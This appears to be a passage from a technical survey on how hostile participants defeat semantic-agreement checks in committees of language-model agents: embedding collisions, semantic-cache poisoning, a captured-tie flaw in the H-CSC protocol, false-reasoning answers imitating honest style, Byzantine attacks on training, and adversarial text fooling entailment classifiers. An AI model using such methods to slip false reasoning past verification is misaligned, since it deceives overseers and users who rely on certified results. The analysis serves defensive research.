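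Song and colleagues tested collisions, which are unrelated texts that a model judges to be similar, on a model that decides whether two questions from the website Quora are paraphrases. The model accepted the collisions with an average confidence of 97%. The researchers note that a site which merges duplicate questions would merge the attacker's text with someone else's. In a document search, inserting collisions into irrelevant documents moved their median rank from 1,000 to about 10. Many of the collisions were gibberish, which a filter could catch by measuring how improbable the wording is, so the researchers also produced more fluent ones. In a task where a model selects a reply to a message, the unrestricted collisions ranked first 99% of the time and the fluent ones 86%.

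An attacker in a committee needs more than a high score, because the text must also carry the attacker's message. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, fixed the start of each text to a statement of their choice and optimised only the words that followed. They tested nine encoders with 50 search queries each, and in every case their text ranked first among 8.8 million passages. Five of the encoders use cosine similarity, so their results translate into angles:

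| Encoder | Similarity to the query, statement alone | Similarity with optimised words | Corresponding angles (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 0.971 | 0.82 → 0.24 |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 0.974 | 1.55 → 0.23 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 0.957 | 1.16 → 0.29 |
| MPNet | 0.001 | 0.955 | 1.57 → 0.30 |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 0.832 | 1.40 → 0.59 |

All five texts ended up within 0.65 radians of the target, but that threshold does not mean the same thing for every encoder. Under E5, even the unmodified, unrelated statement was only 0.82 radians from the target.

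An attacker does not need to know the exact target. Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted whole topics by optimising texts towards the average embedding of a sample of queries about each topic. With six of the nine encoders, ten such texts reached the top ten results for more than half of the unseen queries on a topic, averaged over eight topics. A committee member could similarly collect likely honest answers from public models and optimise towards their average embedding.

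The attack requires access to the encoder's internal parameters, and its main version adds 100 tokens of mostly meaningless text, which a person would notice and a filter for improbable wording can catch. But many encoders are public, including most of the best-performing ones, and a version that added only ten tokens kept most of its success against such a filter. The attack also worked on newer encoders built from large language models, such as Qwen3-Embedding.

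### Evidence from semantic caches

Commercial services already treat texts that are close in embedding space as equivalent. A *semantic cache* stores a language model's answers and reuses them when a new question is close enough to an old one, instead of running the model again. If many users share the cache, one user's question can determine the answer another receives.

In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could plant an answer in a cache and have it returned for other people's questions. They succeeded in 82% of attempts on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba's cloud, without knowing which encoders these services used. They also succeeded in 88% of text attempts on GPTCache, an open-source cache, even though it selects candidates by their embeddings and then compares them using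 a different, more accurate model.

GPTCache's default threshold is a similarity of 0.8. This corresponds to an angle of 0.64 radians, almost the same as the one Xu and Ounis chose for a different encoder. The attackers' questions averaged a similarity of 0.87 when the attackers did not know the encoder and 0.94 when they did.

Wu and colleagues also tested existing defences that look for improbable wording, rephrase the input, or classify it as hostile or harmless. These had low F1 scores, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Their own defence scored 0.87, where 1 is perfect. If its two kinds of error were equally common, it would miss 13% of attacks and 13% of its alarms would be false. Wu and colleagues say complete protection remains difficult.

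A cache is easier to attack than a committee vote because the attacker can check whether an attempt worked and try again, and a single match is enough. In a vote, the attacker would also need honest answers alongside the hostile text to make up a quorum. The cache attacks still show that people outside a company can defeat embedding comparisons in working systems.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, argue that the weakness is inherent. They compare an embedding to a hash. Because a secure hash scatters similar inputs, it is hard to find two that match. A semantic cache needs the opposite, because small changes of wording must still produce a match. The researchers express part of the problem as an inequality. If h is the share of questions that match a stored answer, and c is the share for which that answer would be correct, then

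share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − c/h

A cache can correctly return a stored answer only for questions that the answer fits. If the answer is correct for 30% of questions but the cache returns it for 40%, at least a quarter of those matches are wrong, even without an attacker.

The inequality is informative only when h is larger than c, so it does not prove that every semantic comparison must fail. A check that matched all texts with the same meaning and no others would make no errors. The argument applies to encoders because they also place some texts with different meanings close together, and the experiments confirm that attackers can exploit this. Zhang and colleagues redirected 86% of responses in their main test, and attack texts made for one encoder also worked on another.

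### The H-CSC protocol

Attackers do not always need specially written text. Xu and Ounis found a cheaper way to capture a result in their own protocol, H-CSC, short for Hierarchical Certified Semantic Commitment. One round works as follows:

1. Each participant submits a verdict with a confidence level, a list of evidence and a rationale. A broadcast procedure ensures that all honest participants work from the same set of submissions.
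2. An encoder turns each submission into an embedding.
3. The software groups submissions by verdict and selects the largest group. If two groups are equal, a fixed order decides: "support" beats "refute", which beats "insufficient evidence". If the selected group has fewer than 2f+1 members, the round ends without a result.
4. Within that group, the software looks for a semantic cluster of at least 2f+1 submissions, using the 0.65-radian threshold.
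5. If it finds one, it averages the cluster's embeddings, rounds the result and hashes it together with the verdict. This produces a semantic record. If it finds none, it can still produce a record of the verdict alone, provided that this verdict leads by at least one vote.
6. At least 2f+1 members of the cluster, or of the verdict group, must sign the record.

Xu and Ounis recommend restoring the ball test that their software left out of step 4, where it would apply to the largest connected component. This would stop the protocol from certifying long chains, but it would also let attackers block semantic records. Suppose all ten participants give the same verdict, with five honest rationales at 0 and three at 1.8. The five would normally form a valid cluster. Two hostile rationales at 0.6 and 1.2 connect everything into one component that fails the ball test, so the protocol records only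 the verdict. To avoid this, the software would have to search for the largest ball directly. Here, the largest is the ball around 0.6, which holds seven submissions, five of them honest.

### Capturing a tie

Xu and Ounis found one flaw in practice, the captured tie described earlier. In their main experiment, where all ten agents were based on GPT-4o-mini, two hostile votes turned a five-to-three split among honest agents into a certified result for the minority on one of the 50 claims about climate change. The reference answer agreed with the honest majority.

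The protocol required a one-vote lead for verdict-only records but not for semantic records, which it tried to create first. Winning the vote outright would have taken three hostile agents, but a tie took only two. The hostile agents in this round could not see the honest votes, so they tied by luck. An attacker who votes last could create a tie deliberately.

The repair takes four lines of code and applies the same minimum lead to both kinds of record. Xu and Ounis measured what different minimum leads would cost:

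| Minimum lead in votes | Certified, static attackers | Wrong verdict certified | Certified, rushing attackers | Wrong verdict certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for semantic records, 1 for verdict-only records | 90% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| 1 | 88% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| 2 | 86% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| 3 | 72% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

"Wrong" means that the certified verdict differs from the most common verdict among honest participants. Both columns give shares of all 50 tasks. Xu and Ounis recommend a minimum lead of one vote, which removes the only wrong result. The certification rates of 72% and 64% mentioned earlier are from the strictest setting.

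### How large a lead gives a guarantee

A lead of one vote prevents captured ties, but it does not guarantee the honest verdict. Xu and Ounis prove that this requires a lead greater than f. Let m be the minimum lead. The winning verdict has at least m more votes than any rival, and at most f of its votes are hostile. Removing all hostile votes can therefore reduce its lead by at most f:

lead among honest participants ≥ m − f

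If m is f+1, the winner leads by at least one honest vote. With f = 2, the minimum is three.

A smaller lead allows an attack. Suppose four honest participants choose "insufficient evidence", three choose "support" and one chooses "refute". Two hostile votes for "support" put it ahead by five to four. This satisfies the quorum and the recommended one-vote lead, so "support" is certified even though more honest participants chose "insufficient evidence". Even with a minimum lead of two, the attackers can decide the result when the two leading verdicts have equal honest support.

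No such wrong results occurred in the 50 tasks, but the sample is too small to show that they are rare. The true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. Honest agents were also unanimous on 40% of the tasks, where two hostile votes could not have changed the verdict. The static and rushing attackers used different mixes of attacks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of rushing.

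The guarantee makes it easier for attackers to prevent agreement. By voting for the runner-up, f attackers reduce the honest verdict's lead by f, so honest participants need a lead of at least m + f to be sure of a result. With two attackers, that is three votes at the recommended setting and five at the setting that guarantees the verdict. A six-to-two split among the honest participants, a lead of four, is enough at the recommended setting but not at the other.

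Requiring a larger semantic cluster doesn't avoid this drawback. Xu and Ounis show that a cluster guarantees the honest majority's verdict if it has more than (n + f)/2 members, which means at least seven of ten. Seven matching votes leave at most three for any other verdict, so the lead is already at least four. The larger cluster requirement reduced semantic records from 74% of tasks to 34% with static attackers, and from 72% to 28% with rushing ones. When the researchers added a three-vote minimum for verdict-only records, the protocol certified exactly the same tasks as a plain vote count with the same minimum and no embeddings.

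## Can an answer with false reasoning stay inside the honest cluster?

A verdict-preserving attack gives the same verdict as the majority but supports it with false reasoning, so only the semantic test can keep it out of the certified cluster. Xu and Ounis ran 40 of these attacks against their H-CSC protocol. Of these, 35 entered the certified clusters, and every round certified a result supported by at least one hostile answer.

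### The withdrawn claim

In the first version of their paper, Xu and Ounis reported that no hostile answer entered a certified cluster when the attackers were rushing, and they took this as a sign that the protocol was safe. They have since withdrawn that reading because the attacks never reached the semantic test.

H-CSC groups answers by verdict before it compares embeddings. The original attackers reversed the claim, omitted evidence, invented a cause or fabricated details, always aiming for a verdict other than the most common honest one. An attacker that voted "refute" against an honest majority for "support" went into a different group, so its embedding made no difference. None of the 100 answers from rushing attackers matched the leading honest verdict. With static attackers, 22 of 100 answers happened to match it, and hostile answers made up an average of 6.9% of the certified clusters.

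The first version also argued that a hostile answer near the edge of the honest cluster would usually make the protocol abort, but the protocol never aborted in the new experiment.

### Attacks that keep the verdict

The new experiment used ten claims from Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about climate change, each with evidence and a reference verdict. The reference verdict was "insufficient evidence" for four claims, "refute" for three and "support" for three. Each committee had eight honest and two hostile participants. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers, using five different instructions for the honest participants, such as to be concise or sceptical.

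Every attack gave the leading honest verdict and cited only evidence that belonged to the claim. A *scope shift* widens or narrows the conclusion by changing a time span, a quantity or the strength of a causal link. A *reasoning substitution* replaces the argument with one that the cited evidence does not support. The attacker wrote each type in a plain version and in a version that imitated the vocabulary, sentence structure, length and confidence of the honest answers.

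In an invented example, the claim is that a certain glacier has shrunk since 1980. Evidence item E1 is a survey that found that its area fell from 12 to 9 square kilometres between 1980 and 2020. An honest participant answers: "Support. Surveys show that the glacier lost a quarter of its area between 1980 and 2020 (E1)."

| Attack | Plain version | Version imitating the honest style |
|---|---|---|
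| Scope shift | "Support. Glaciers all over the region are a quarter smaller now (E1)." | "Support. Surveys show that the region's glaciers lost a quarter of their area between 1980 and 2020 (E1)." |
| Reasoning substitution | "Support. Dust from mining has been melting the ice (E1)." | "Support. Surveys show that mining dust melted a quarter of the glacier between 1980 and 2020 (E1)." |

All four verdicts are correct and all four citations are real, but E1 covers only one glacier and does not mention dust.

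The encoder's input contains the verdict, confidence level, evidence list, rationale and a short statement of the claim. An attacker that copies the honest verdict and evidence list therefore matches part of the honest text before it writes its rationale.

### How many attacks got in

Xu and Ounis filled the two hostile places on each committee with attacks and ran the actual protocol. They measured each attack's distance from the honest centre, which is the geometric median of the honest embeddings (the point with the smallest total distance to all of them).

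| Attack | Style | Within 0.65 radians of the honest centre | Admitted to the certified cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope shift | Plain | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Scope shift | Imitating | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reasoning substitution | Plain | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Reasoning substitution | Imitating | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A signed majority vote that ignored the rationales would have admitted all 40, so the semantic test stopped only five.

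The samples are small. Xu and Ounis put the uncertainty at about 15 percentage points, which is reasonable for all 40 attacks together but too narrow for a single row. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and ten in ten are compatible with a rate as low as 69%. Imitation brought only four more attacks within the radius, which could be due to chance.

The experiment also used a single attacker model, which had written the honest answers too, and this may have made imitation easier. Xu and Ounis argue that a stronger attacker could only get into the honest cluster more often. Their attackers worked from written instructions alone and, unlike those in Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments, could not calculate which words would move an embedding.

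More attacks entered the cluster than lay within the radius, partly because some were chained to it through honest answers. The protocol's fallback probably contributed too, because a verdict-only record accepts the whole majority group. Widening the radius to 0.85 radians reduced the number of admitted attacks from 35 to 34. A wider radius can only add links, so the semantic test should have admitted at least as many. At least one of the 35 therefore probably entered through a verdict-only record.

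A round counts as certifying a corrupted result if any of its certified answers is hostile, even if that answer has little or no effect on the record. A verdict-only record contains no reasoning, so a false rationale cannot alter it. A semantic record contains the average of the cluster's embeddings, which two hostile answers among eight honest ones may barely move. The main danger is that a reader will treat every rationale in the certified group as endorsed by the committee.

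### Did the attacks do harm?

Admitting the hostile rationales would hardly matter if they were no worse than the honest ones. To check this, Xu and Ounis had GPT-4o score answers from 0 to 10 on how well the evidence supported them, without telling it which answers were hostile.

| | Honest answers | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 8 or more | 82% | 20% |
| Score of 4 or less | 2% | 32% |
| Average number of unsupported statements | 0.93 | 2.20 |

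The worst attack that the protocol accepted paired a "refute" vote with a rationale saying that the evidence supported the claim and hinting at manipulation. Anyone who relied on the rationale would have concluded the opposite of the certified verdict.

Most attacks were milder. A fifth of them scored at least 8, so the penetration figures include some answers that did little damage by this measure. About 18% of honest answers also scored poorly, at 7 or less, and one that cited no evidence scored 2, as low as the worst admitted attack. These scores come from a single model, and nobody compared them with human ratings.

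Attacks with lower scores tended to lie farther from the honest centre (the correlation between harm and distance was 0.43, 95% CI 0.13 to 0.65). Scope shifts, which entered every cluster, had median scores of 6 to 7, while reasoning substitutions had medians of 4.5 to 5.5. The embeddings therefore carried some information about harm, but the protocol made little use of it.

### Honest answers vary more than attacks stand out

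The difficulty is that honest answers are themselves widely scattered. *Honest dispersion* is how far honest answers lie from their centre, and *attack displacement* is how far a hostile answer lies from that same centre. For each honest answer, Xu and Ounis calculated the centre from only the other honest answers, because including the answer would pull the centre towards it.

Honest answers had a median distance of 0.528 radians, a 90th percentile of 0.992 and a maximum of 1.281. The median distances for the four attack types ranged from 0.58 to 0.85.

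Suppose a committee wants a radius r that keeps at least 90% of honest answers and excludes more than half of the attacks of a given type. If H₉₀ is the 90th percentile of honest distances and A₅₀ is the median distance of the attacks, then r must satisfy

H₉₀ ≤ r < A₅₀

A radius can meet both conditions only if H₉₀ is smaller than A₅₀. H₉₀ is 0.992 and the largest A₅₀ is 0.85, so no radius meets both for any of the attacks.

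| Radius (rad) | Honest answers inside | Attacks inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.528 | 50% | Fewer than half of each type |
| 0.65 | Between 50% and 90% | 30% to 90%, depending on the type |
| 0.85 | Between 50% and 90% | At least half of each type |
| 0.992 | 90% | More than half of each type |

In a larger sample of 50 claims, the 90th percentile of honest distances was about 0.94, still above every attack median from the smaller experiment. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers, checking distance from the centre caught 0% to 8% of attacks, depending on the attack type.

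Keeping 90% of honest answers is a strict standard, since five of the eight are enough for a quorum. A lower standard would allow a smaller radius, but this would help more against reasoning substitution than against the attacks closest to the centre. The median distance for those closest attacks is 0.58 radians, only 0.05 more than the honest median, so a radius that kept five of eight honest answers would probably still admit around half of these attacks.

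The figures may also overstate the dispersion relevant to H-CSC, which compares only answers with the same verdict. They cover all eight honest answers to each claim, including any that gave a minority verdict, and answers that share a verdict are probably closer together. The attacks always gave the leading verdict, so differing verdicts did not add to their dispersion.

How much answers with false reasoning overlap with honest ones depends on what the filter measures and on the format of the answers. Xu and Ounis's conclusion that no semantic filter can work on answers this varied, whether it uses embeddings, entailment or a language model as judge, is therefore too broad. A simple comparison of vocabulary caught far more of the same attacks.

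### Why a stricter radius backfires

In H-CSC, tightening the radius makes the protocol bypass the semantic test. Xu and Ounis reduced it in steps from 0.85 to 0.45 radians:

| | Radius 0.85 | Radius 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that produced a semantic record | 100% | 0% |
| Attacks admitted | 85% | 100% |
| Honest answers kept | 74% | 38% |
| Harm of the worst admitted attack (10 minus its score) | 8 | 8 |

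At 0.45 radians, the honest answers were too far apart to form a semantic cluster of five, so every round fell back to a verdict-only record, for which any answer with the winning verdict qualifies. If both attackers were among the five signers of each record, three of the eight honest answers would remain, which matches the 38% kept.

Removing the fallback would stop attacks from entering this way, but the protocol would then abort whenever honest participants agreed on the verdict but explained it differently. An earlier design without the fallback, which also compared answers across verdicts and used a radius of 0.55, certified a result on about half of the 50 tasks in the main experiment, compared with about 90% for H-CSC.

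### Hiding within honest variation

Researchers had already found this weakness in distributed learning, where many computers, called workers, train one model together. In each round, every worker uses its own share of the data to propose a change to the model's parameters, and a server combines the proposals. Honest proposals differ because the workers have different data. Robust combination rules are meant to discard proposals that lie too far from the rest.

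Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that hostile workers can do serious damage without standing out. Their attack has three steps:

1. The hostile workers calculate honest proposals from their own data, and use them to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter across all workers.
2. They choose a multiple z small enough that some honest workers will probably lie even farther from the mean.
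3. They all submit μ + zσ for every parameter.

The attackers do not need to see anyone else's data. An attacker on a committee of language models could similarly estimate the spread of honest answers by asking public models the same question.

One target is the trimmed mean, which averages only the values closest to the median. In an example from Baruch and colleagues, 24 of 50 workers are hostile. To control the median, they need a majority of 26, so two honest workers must report values more extreme than theirs. Baruch and colleagues set z, the attackers' distance from the mean in standard deviations, at 1.75, because about 4% of normally distributed values lie above that point and 4% of 50 is two. But only 26 workers are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one. To expect two honest workers beyond them, the attackers would have to lower z to about 1.43, which still allows a substantial shift.

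In one experiment, 51 workers trained a model to classify small photographs. About 20% of them were hostile, the same share as in the H-CSC committees, and these workers shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy.

| Rule for combining proposals | How it works | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Uses the single proposal closest to its nearest neighbours | 66% |
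| Bulyan | Selects proposals with Krum, then takes a trimmed mean | 52% |
| Trimmed mean | Averages the values closest to the median | 45% |
| Plain average | Uses every proposal | 28% |

The plain average did best because the honest majority diluted the attack. If 20% of workers shift a value by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. The robust rules gave the attackers' proposals more weight because those proposals looked typical. However, a single worker can still distort a plain average by submitting one enormous value.

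In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) found a related gap in the theory. Many robust rules guarantee that the combined proposal stays within a certain distance of the honest mean, but in training the direction of the change matters most, and a small change in the wrong direction makes the model worse. In their example, three honest workers propose −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two hostile workers propose −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which an honest worker proposed and which is close to the honest mean but has the opposite sign.

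*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both attacks in one formula. If ḡ estimates the honest proposal, every hostile worker sends

ḡ + ζa

where a is the direction of the attack and ζ is its size. In *A Little Is Enough*, a follows the honest standard deviations. In *Fall of Empires*, a is −ḡ. With ζ = 1.1, the hostile workers send −0.1ḡ, one-tenth of the honest change in reverse.

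Xu and Ounis describe their result as the natural-language counterpart of these attacks. In both settings, variation among honest participants makes an attacker harder to detect. False reasoning may need to differ even less from honest submissions to do harm. A hostile worker does damage by moving the combined proposal, and a small bias can build up over many rounds of training. A false rationale misleads through its wording, even if its embedding lies exactly at the honest centre. If an honest and a hostile answer with the same verdict have identical embeddings, no rule that uses only embeddings and verdicts can tell them apart.

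### Tight clusters and correct verdicts

Participants who collude can mislead a protocol that treats close agreement as a sign that an answer is reliable, because they can agree more closely than honest participants who work independently. Krum relies on a similar idea, and Xie and colleagues exploited it by having hostile workers submit identical copies of a small reversed change. The copies had no distance between them, so Krum could select one as the best-supported proposal.

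Xu and Ounis tested whether tight clusters predicted correct verdicts in their main experiment, which used the original attacks and 50 tasks. They measured tightness as the distance from the best-placed member to the farthest one, and as the distance between the two members farthest apart. They compared both measures with the winning verdict's vote lead. An AUROC above 0.5 would mean that correct rounds tended to have tighter clusters, or larger leads, than wrong ones.

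| Predictor | AUROC, static attackers | AUROC, rushing attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from best-placed member to farthest | 0.422 | 0.395 |
| Distance between the two farthest members | 0.326 | 0.391 |
| Lead in votes | 0.730 | 0.630 |

Tightness did worse than guessing, while the vote lead, which needs no encoder, had some predictive value.

It is unclear which verdicts Xu and Ounis counted as correct when calculating these figures. They describe the standard as agreement with the most common honest verdict. By that standard, the protocol certified one wrong verdict with static attackers and none with rushing attackers, and an AUROC cannot be calculated without wrong verdicts. They may instead have used the reference verdicts in Climate-FEVER, which differed from the certified verdict on 11 of the 50 tasks in each setting. With so few errors, chance could easily move an AUROC by 0.1.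 The data give no reason to trust a tight cluster more, but they are too sparse to show that tight clusters are less reliable.

The same caution applies to comparing the two kinds of record. With static attackers, 10 of 37 semantic records (27%) disagreed with the reference verdict, compared with 1 of 8 verdict-only records (12.5%). The rounds in the two groups may also have differed in difficulty, because the protocol produced a verdict-only record only when the semantic test had failed.

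## Can a subtly different answer pass an entailment check?

An entailment check processes two answers together, so it can in principle detect a changed word that barely changes an embedding. It can still make two kinds of error. In a *wrong merge*, the check accepts a different answer as equivalent, which lets a false claim into the honest cluster. In a *wrong split*, it rejects a faithful paraphrase, which divides participants who agree and may leave them short of a quorum.

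### How often each error occurs

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes an audit of clusters that an NLI classifier had formed from short answers. A language model checked the clusters, and people reviewed its judgements. The clustering was 94% accurate, and most of the errors separated answers that meant the same thing, often long-winded refusals that amounted to "I don't know".

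Another audit, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), covered only pairs of reworded test questions that an automatic pipeline had accepted as equivalent. Human judges agreed with the pipeline on 96.9% to 98.0% of the 1,072 pairs, depending on the question set. The other 2% to 3% were wrong merges, but the audit didn't measure how many good paraphrases the pipeline rejected.

*BEACON* (2026), a method for detecting fabricated answers, merges two answers when an NLI classifier gives entailment a probability of at least 0.5 in each direction. A designer could raise this threshold to reduce wrong merges, but that would cause more wrong splits.

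Neither of these audits involved an attacker. Someone attacking the check can look for wording that makes it wrongly merge two answers, so a low error rate on ordinary answers offers little protection.

### Weak points in how systems apply the check

Some wrong merges would occur even if the NLI model made no mistakes, and the simplest case is a test that checks entailment in only one direction. Suppose the honest answer is "The drug helped adults but not children." If the software checks only whether the honest answer entails the leader's, the leader can leave out the warning and submit "The drug helped adults." If it checks only whether the leader's answer entails the honest one, the leader can repeat the honest sentence and add "and the manufacturer hid two deaths." A text entails everything it states, so this second test accepts almost any addition, true or false.

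A rule that requires only *no contradiction* between answers is weaker still. "The drug helped adults, according to a trial in Norway" and "The drug helped adults because it lowers blood pressure" do not contradict each other, but neither entails the other, so this rule merges them while two-way entailment keeps them separate. An invented reason seldom contradicts a different, honest reason, so the rule would do little against verdict-preserving attacks.

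Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, a method for deciding when software can act on a model's answer, proposes a rule of this kind for dates, in which a missing month or day matches anything. "2000" is then compatible with both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, although those two dates are incompatible with each other. None of Chejarla's experiments used dates, but the example shows what happens when equivalence is not transitive. Suppose one participant says that a museum opened in 2000, another says January 2000 and a third says February 2000. The greedy grouping algorithm compares each new answer with one representative per cluster, so the result depends on the order:

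| Order of processing | Resulting clusters |
|---|---|
| 2000, January, February | All three together |
| January, 2000, February | January and 2000 / February |
| February, 2000, January | February and 2000 / January |

A dishonest participant could merge two honest groups that disagree by submitting a vague answer, if that answer comes first. This requires no special search for words. A text halfway between two groups has the same effect in embedding space.

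Comparing each answer with a single representative also hides conflicts between details. Suppose the representative is "The ferry sank", and the software treats extra detail as harmless. It will accept both "The ferry sank after hitting a rock" and "The ferry sank after an explosion" without comparing the two. Chejarla describes this pattern as a star, in which every answer is compared only with the one at the centre. Protocols in which validators compare their own answers with the leader's have the same shape, so a dishonest leader can choose how vague the central answer is.

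Attackers can also exploit length limits. In some of their experiments in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) capped each pair of answers at 100 tokens in total and shortened the longer answer first. When both answers are long, each keeps about 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. The cap may have made little difference in those experiments, because the questions called for short factual answers. But with rationales of several sentences, an attacker could copy an honest opening and put the false reason after the cutoff. A system can avoid this by rejecting answers that are too long, or by using a classifier built for long texts, as *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does.

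Even when the software reads all of a long answer, a single score can hide one changed sentence. Suppose it scores ten sentences separately and averages the results. If nine have an entailment probability of 0.98 and the false one has 0.05, the average is 0.89, far above a threshold of 0.5.

### Small changes that reverse the meaning

The classifier itself can also overlook an important word. These invented pairs show changes that leave most of a sentence intact:

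| Change | Honest answer | Altered answer | Does either entail the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "The plant closed for 12 days." | "The plant closed for 21 days." | Neither |
| Quantifier | "Most wells were clean." | "All wells were clean." | Altered entails honest |
| Negation | "The leak was not deliberate." | "The leak was deliberate." | Neither |
| Time span | "Lead levels fell from 2010 to 2020." | "Lead levels fell from 2010 to 2015." | Neither |
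| Cause | "Lead levels fell after the plant closed." | "Lead levels fell because the plant closed." | Altered entails honest |
| Roles | "The city sued the company." | "The company sued the city." | Neither |

A correct two-way test rejects all six altered answers. A test that checked only whether the altered answer entails the honest one would accept the ones that change the quantifier or the cause.

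In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS to find out whether classifiers detect such differences. They suspected that models took shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from the same words. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, and the shortcuts gave the right label for only half of them.

Four models, including Google's BERT, labelled nearly all the pairs correctly when the shortcuts gave the right answer. When the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. All four models were trained on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. MNLI contains 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, so training did little to discourage the shortcut.

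Swapped roles are the most worrying case for a committee. BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Checking entailment in both directions does not help, because both sentences contain the same words and the shortcut works either way. It does help with some other errors. BERT often inferred "The doctor resigned" from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", but the reverse check would require it to infer a second event that isn't in the shorter sentence.

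The best language models now handle negation better. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with overall scores above 90% generally handled it well, although GPT-4o models scored at or below chance on three types of inference without worked examples in the prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on the same content still varied greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix ("impossible") or the word "not" ("not possible").

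### Deliberate attempts to fool a classifier

HANS tested fixed patterns. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues instead paid people to look for a model's mistakes. Each writer received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. Writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again. Other people then checked whether the sentence fit the label.

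The researchers ran three rounds, each against a stronger model trained on the earlier rounds. In the second and third rounds, the software picked a model at random from several trained versions for each attempt.

| Round | Model | Median attempts per confirmed error | Median time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 2 | 125 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa, a stronger successor | 4 | 189 seconds |
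| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 4 | 157 seconds |

People without specialist training needed only two or three minutes to find an error. An attacker on a committee could practise the same way on a private copy of a public classifier before submitting anything.

Retraining RoBERTa on all three rounds helped, but the model still made many errors. Its accuracy on new examples, where guessing would give 33%, rose from 48% to 74% for the first round, from 25% to 49% for the second and from 22% to 44% for the third.

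Programs can search faster than people for word changes that alter a model's label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, which replaces a few words with near-synonyms until the label changes, using only the model's labels and confidence scores. On a standard set of sentence pairs, it cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% by changing an average of 18.5% of the words, with about 60 queries per example.

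Some of these successes were not really errors by the model, because the altered wording changed the correct label. Human judges gave the original and altered sentences the same label in only 85% of cases. Jin and colleagues note that changing "kid" to "girl" can turn an entailed sentence into a neutral one. Even allowing for such cases, the effect is very large. Training BERT on adversarial examples raised its accuracy under attack only from 4.0% to 8.3%.

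Many grouping methods still use classifiers about as old as BERT and RoBERTa. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 2020 model trained on MNLI. In November 2026, both Vashurin and colleagues and *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) still used this kind of model to group answers. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, found that a classifier of this type scored 91% on MNLI but 50%, 33% and 36% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI.

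Arakelyan and colleagues also tested whether harmless rewording changes a classifier's decisions. They took sentence pairs that the classifier had labelled correctly and had a language model write five versions of each second sentence. They kept only the versions that the classifier labelled as both entailing the original and entailed by it, then ran the classifier on the first sentence paired with each remaining version.

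If the first sentence entails the second, it also entails any sentence equivalent to the second. Yet at least one of the five rewordings changed the label for 12.9% of MNLI pairs, averaged over six classifiers, and for 23.7% of pairs from other collections. For DeBERTa-large, the figure ranged from 11.5% on MNLI to 44.7% on the last round of Adversarial NLI.

Some label changes could be legitimate. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (2023) reports a manual check of its own paraphrases, which found 52 cases, or 4%, where a close paraphrase changed the correct label. But human judges rated as equivalent 99% of a sample of 100 rewordings from Arakelyan and colleagues, so shifts in meaning probably explain only a small part of the effect.

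This inconsistency can lead a committee to exclude an honest participant from the cluster over an unlucky choice of words. It also lets an attacker try several wordings and submit one that gets in. The percentages do not translate directly into failure rates for grouping, because Arakelyan and colleagues tested entailment only from the first sentence to the second.

### Language models as judges

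A general language model can replace the classifier. It can read longer texts, take the question into account and follow instructions about which differences matter. It can also recognise equivalent answers that share no words. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "Poland" and "The early Polish state", which a word-overlap score would treat as completely different.

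That work also compared a small judge, Qwen3 4B, with a 235-billion-parameter version. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average, and the small judge erred mostly by rejecting less obvious rewordings. A small judge may therefore be more likely to split equivalent answers than to merge different ones.

Results on harder material are less reassuring. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts and a language model judge, one of two Qwen2.5 models, scored 100 lists of five answers based on how the answers grouped by meaning. The judge matched the experts' score exactly on 66% of the lists and came within one point on 91%.

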